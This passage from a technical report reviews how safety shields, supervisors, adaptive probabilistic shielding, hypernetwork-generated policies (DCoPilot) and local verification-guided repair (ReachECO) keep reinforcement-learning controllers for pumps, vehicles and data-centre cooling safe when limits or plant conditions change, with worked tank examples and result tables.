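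Stolz and colleagues trained five policies and ran each for 100 episodes in every setting. When they changed the vehicle but not the shield, collisions occurred mainly with weak brakes or a high mass. Updating the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions in all settings without any change to the policies. The updated shield had exact values for the mass and forces. On a real plant, engineers would have to notice that these values had changed and measure them.

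A shield can also use a model estimated from data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. During training, a program counts what happens after each action. Every 1,000 episodes, it turns the counts into probability intervals, assumes the worst values within them, and computes a new shield. The shield permits an action if the controller can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits the safest action and any within one percentage point of it.

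The table compares this shield with ordinary training in five simulated tasks. The figures are averages over 100 training runs, and the percentages are the probabilities that the final policy produces an unsafe episode.

| Task | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, adaptive shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between a safe and a risky road | 40.1% | 0.0% | 9.57 | 5.12 |
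| Passing checkpoints near a gravity well | 99.2% | 3.9% | 30.35 | 8.27 |
| Getting around a predator | 9.0% | 4.5% | 6.62 | 5.27 |
| Avoiding sinkholes | 3.7% | 3.6% | 65.62 | 57.05 |
| Avoiding another aircraft | 7.3% | 8.3% | 14.36 | 14.89 |

The shield helped most in tasks where risky actions brought high rewards. It did not help in the aircraft task, because the learner had gathered most of its data on one imperfect route. The shield therefore rated that route as safer than less familiar ones and kept the learner on it.

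With this method, the controller keeps learning alongside the shield, so its policy changes too. Rewards fell after some shield updates and recovered as the policy adapted, which a frozen policy could not do. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same. If a pump failed to start in 1% of 1,000 attempts and, after wear, in 10% of the next 100, a simple count across all attempts would put the risk at 20/1,100, or 1.8%. The adaptive traffic shields described earlier would react much faster because they rely mostly on the latest observation.

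### When the supervisor becomes the controller

Even a correctly updated supervisor can leave the plant running badly. Suppose the example tank's learned controller orders "on" below 0.40 and "off" otherwise, and demand is steady at 0.07 an hour. The pump must then run 7 hours in every 12.

With the lower limit at 0.2, the controller gives all seven "on" commands, in one run of three hours and one of four, and the supervisor never intervenes. With the limit at 0.35, the supervisor holds the level between 0.41 and 0.52. Because the level never drops below 0.40, the controller proposes "off" every hour, and the supervisor overrides it seven times to turn the pump on. The override rate rises from zero to 58%, and the pump starts five times in 12 hours instead of twice.

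The tank stays within its new limits, but the learned controller no longer decides when to pump. If it had learned to pump when electricity was cheap, that saving would be lost unless the supervisor's rules also accounted for prices.

A rising override rate is therefore an obvious sign that retraining is due, and it is easy to record. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) provides some support by comparing a shield with its own repair method in four benchmarks, each with three obstacle settings. In every benchmark, the settings with more overrides also had lower rewards. In one, overrides over 200 runs rose from 622 to 1,354 while the average reward fell from 56.14 to 51.30. With the repair method, the reward fell only from 57.10 to 54.59, so harder obstacles explain only part of the shield's loss.

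Other results show that the override rate can be misleading. When Stolz and colleagues made the vehicle lighter or gave it stronger acceleration, overrides became more frequent, but the policies earned at least as much reward and reached the goal at least as often. In the mine, one fixed shield overrode only 1% of actions, but its controllers still failed completely. That shield enforced only one of the two rules, and such a shield can have a low override rate simply because it allows violations of the other rule.

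Operators should read the override rate together with compliance and running costs. If overrides and costs both stay higher after the limits change, retraining is probably worthwhile. Recording which commands come from overrides also helps, since in the tank example the supervisor gives every "on" command.

It is less clear how much retraining helps. After each change to the vehicle, Stolz and colleagues tried a short round of further training and a complete retraining that was ten times as long. Both improved results when the vehicle could accelerate harder, but made little difference in many other settings. Stolz and colleagues expect retraining to help more in more complex systems. None of these tests involved a supervised pump, grid or cooling plant whose operator had changed a limit.

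### Generating a policy for new limits

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, avoid retraining in a different way, by generating a new policy for each specification. Their system controls data centre cooling and relies on a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network:

θ = H(μ, ψ)

Here μ describes the heat load from the servers, ψ contains the temperature or humidity limits, and θ is the full set of weights for the policy. Training takes place in a simulator:

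1. A large language model writes several reward functions in which the limits are variables. Li and colleagues test them at the extremes of the planned range and keep the best.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy for each sampled combination of heat load and limits.
3. The hypernetwork learns to produce weights that reproduce the actions of these policies.

When the operator enters new limits, the hypernetwork calculates new weights at once.

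A hypernetwork can reliably produce policies for new limits only within the range of its training examples. Suppose a hypernetwork for the example tank learned from policies for lower limits of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, which start the idle pump below 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. It could learn to add 0.20 to the limit, which gives the correct threshold of 0.475 for a limit of 0.275. For a limit of 0.60 it would give 0.80, and nothing in the output would show the operator that no threshold is safe at that limit.

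Li and colleagues simulated 40 days of operation, with new temperature limits on day 14 and more servers on day 28. The generated policies kept the average violation below 0.1°C throughout. A conventional learned controller, which needed ten days of retraining after each change, reached violations of up to 4°C.

That comparison favors DCoPilot, because the conventional controller retrained while running the plant. In Li and colleagues' simulator, training policies for eight specifications took about eight minutes, so an operator who knew of a change in advance could train a new policy before the change took effect. The conventional controller also had no supervisor, so the test does not show whether DCoPilot is better than an old policy under a supervisor with updated rules.

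A simpler design would give one policy the limits as extra inputs. For specifications between the training examples, this policy missed the intended temperature by an average of 1.22°C, compared with 0.31°C for the hypernetwork. Li and colleagues explain that even a small change in the limits can shift the conditions the policy encounters, so blending actions between known cases works poorly.

DCoPilot replaces every weight in the policy, so tests of the old weights are weak evidence about the new ones. It handles new values for existing limits and changes in heat load, but not a limit on a new quantity or a different cooling layout. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DCoPilot encourages compliance only through the reward and cannot guarantee that the policy will comply. They suggest adding a safety layer during operation, which this report would call a supervisor.

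### Repairing part of a policy

Local corrections are hard to make in an ordinary neural network. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) makes them possible by using a network that divides the possible states into cells and assigns one action to each. Engineers can write this network exactly as a digital circuit.

The program ReachECO calculates every state the plant could reach from a given set of starting states. If some of these are unsafe, it looks for a different action in the cell just before the violation. If no action there helps, it goes back another step, since the mistake may have happened earlier. A solver then chooses one action per cell so that all the repairs work together, while keeping the policy close to the original. The resulting patch changes only the selected cells.

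Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise-control policies that had to avoid hitting the car ahead. The table shows averages for ReachECO and for methods that adjust the whole network by further training.

| Method | Information supplied | Proved safe | Time | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | all unrecoverable states | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Further training with the BBReach verifier | all unrecoverable states | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
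| Further training with the NCubeV verifier | all unrecoverable states | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO | only the collision states | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Further training with STLGym | only the collision states | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

The NCubeV and STLGym rows use ordinary neural networks, so the comparison is not exact. Still, local repair changed far less behaviour than further training did, and the average reward of the five policies rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

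In a navigation task, the original policy had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the verifier could then prove the new policy safe. Some of these cells almost never occurred in the simulated runs. They may have contained rare mistakes that the simulations missed, or the verifier may have been too conservative.

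Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with a few variables, and their program cannot patch the pump controller's D3QN network. They repaired policies that were unsafe from the start and did not test the repair after a change in safety limits. The method should work for a changed limit too, because an engineer can enter the new unsafe states and run the repair again.

For the example tank with its limit at 0.35, the smallest patch would change "off" to "on" for an idle pump below 0.55 and a running pump below 0.43. The supervisor would then have no reason to intervene, and the override rate would fall from 58% to zero. But the plant would run no better, because the pump would receive the same commands as before and still start five times in 12 hours. After such a repair, operators therefore have to rely on costs and pump starts to decide whether to retrain.
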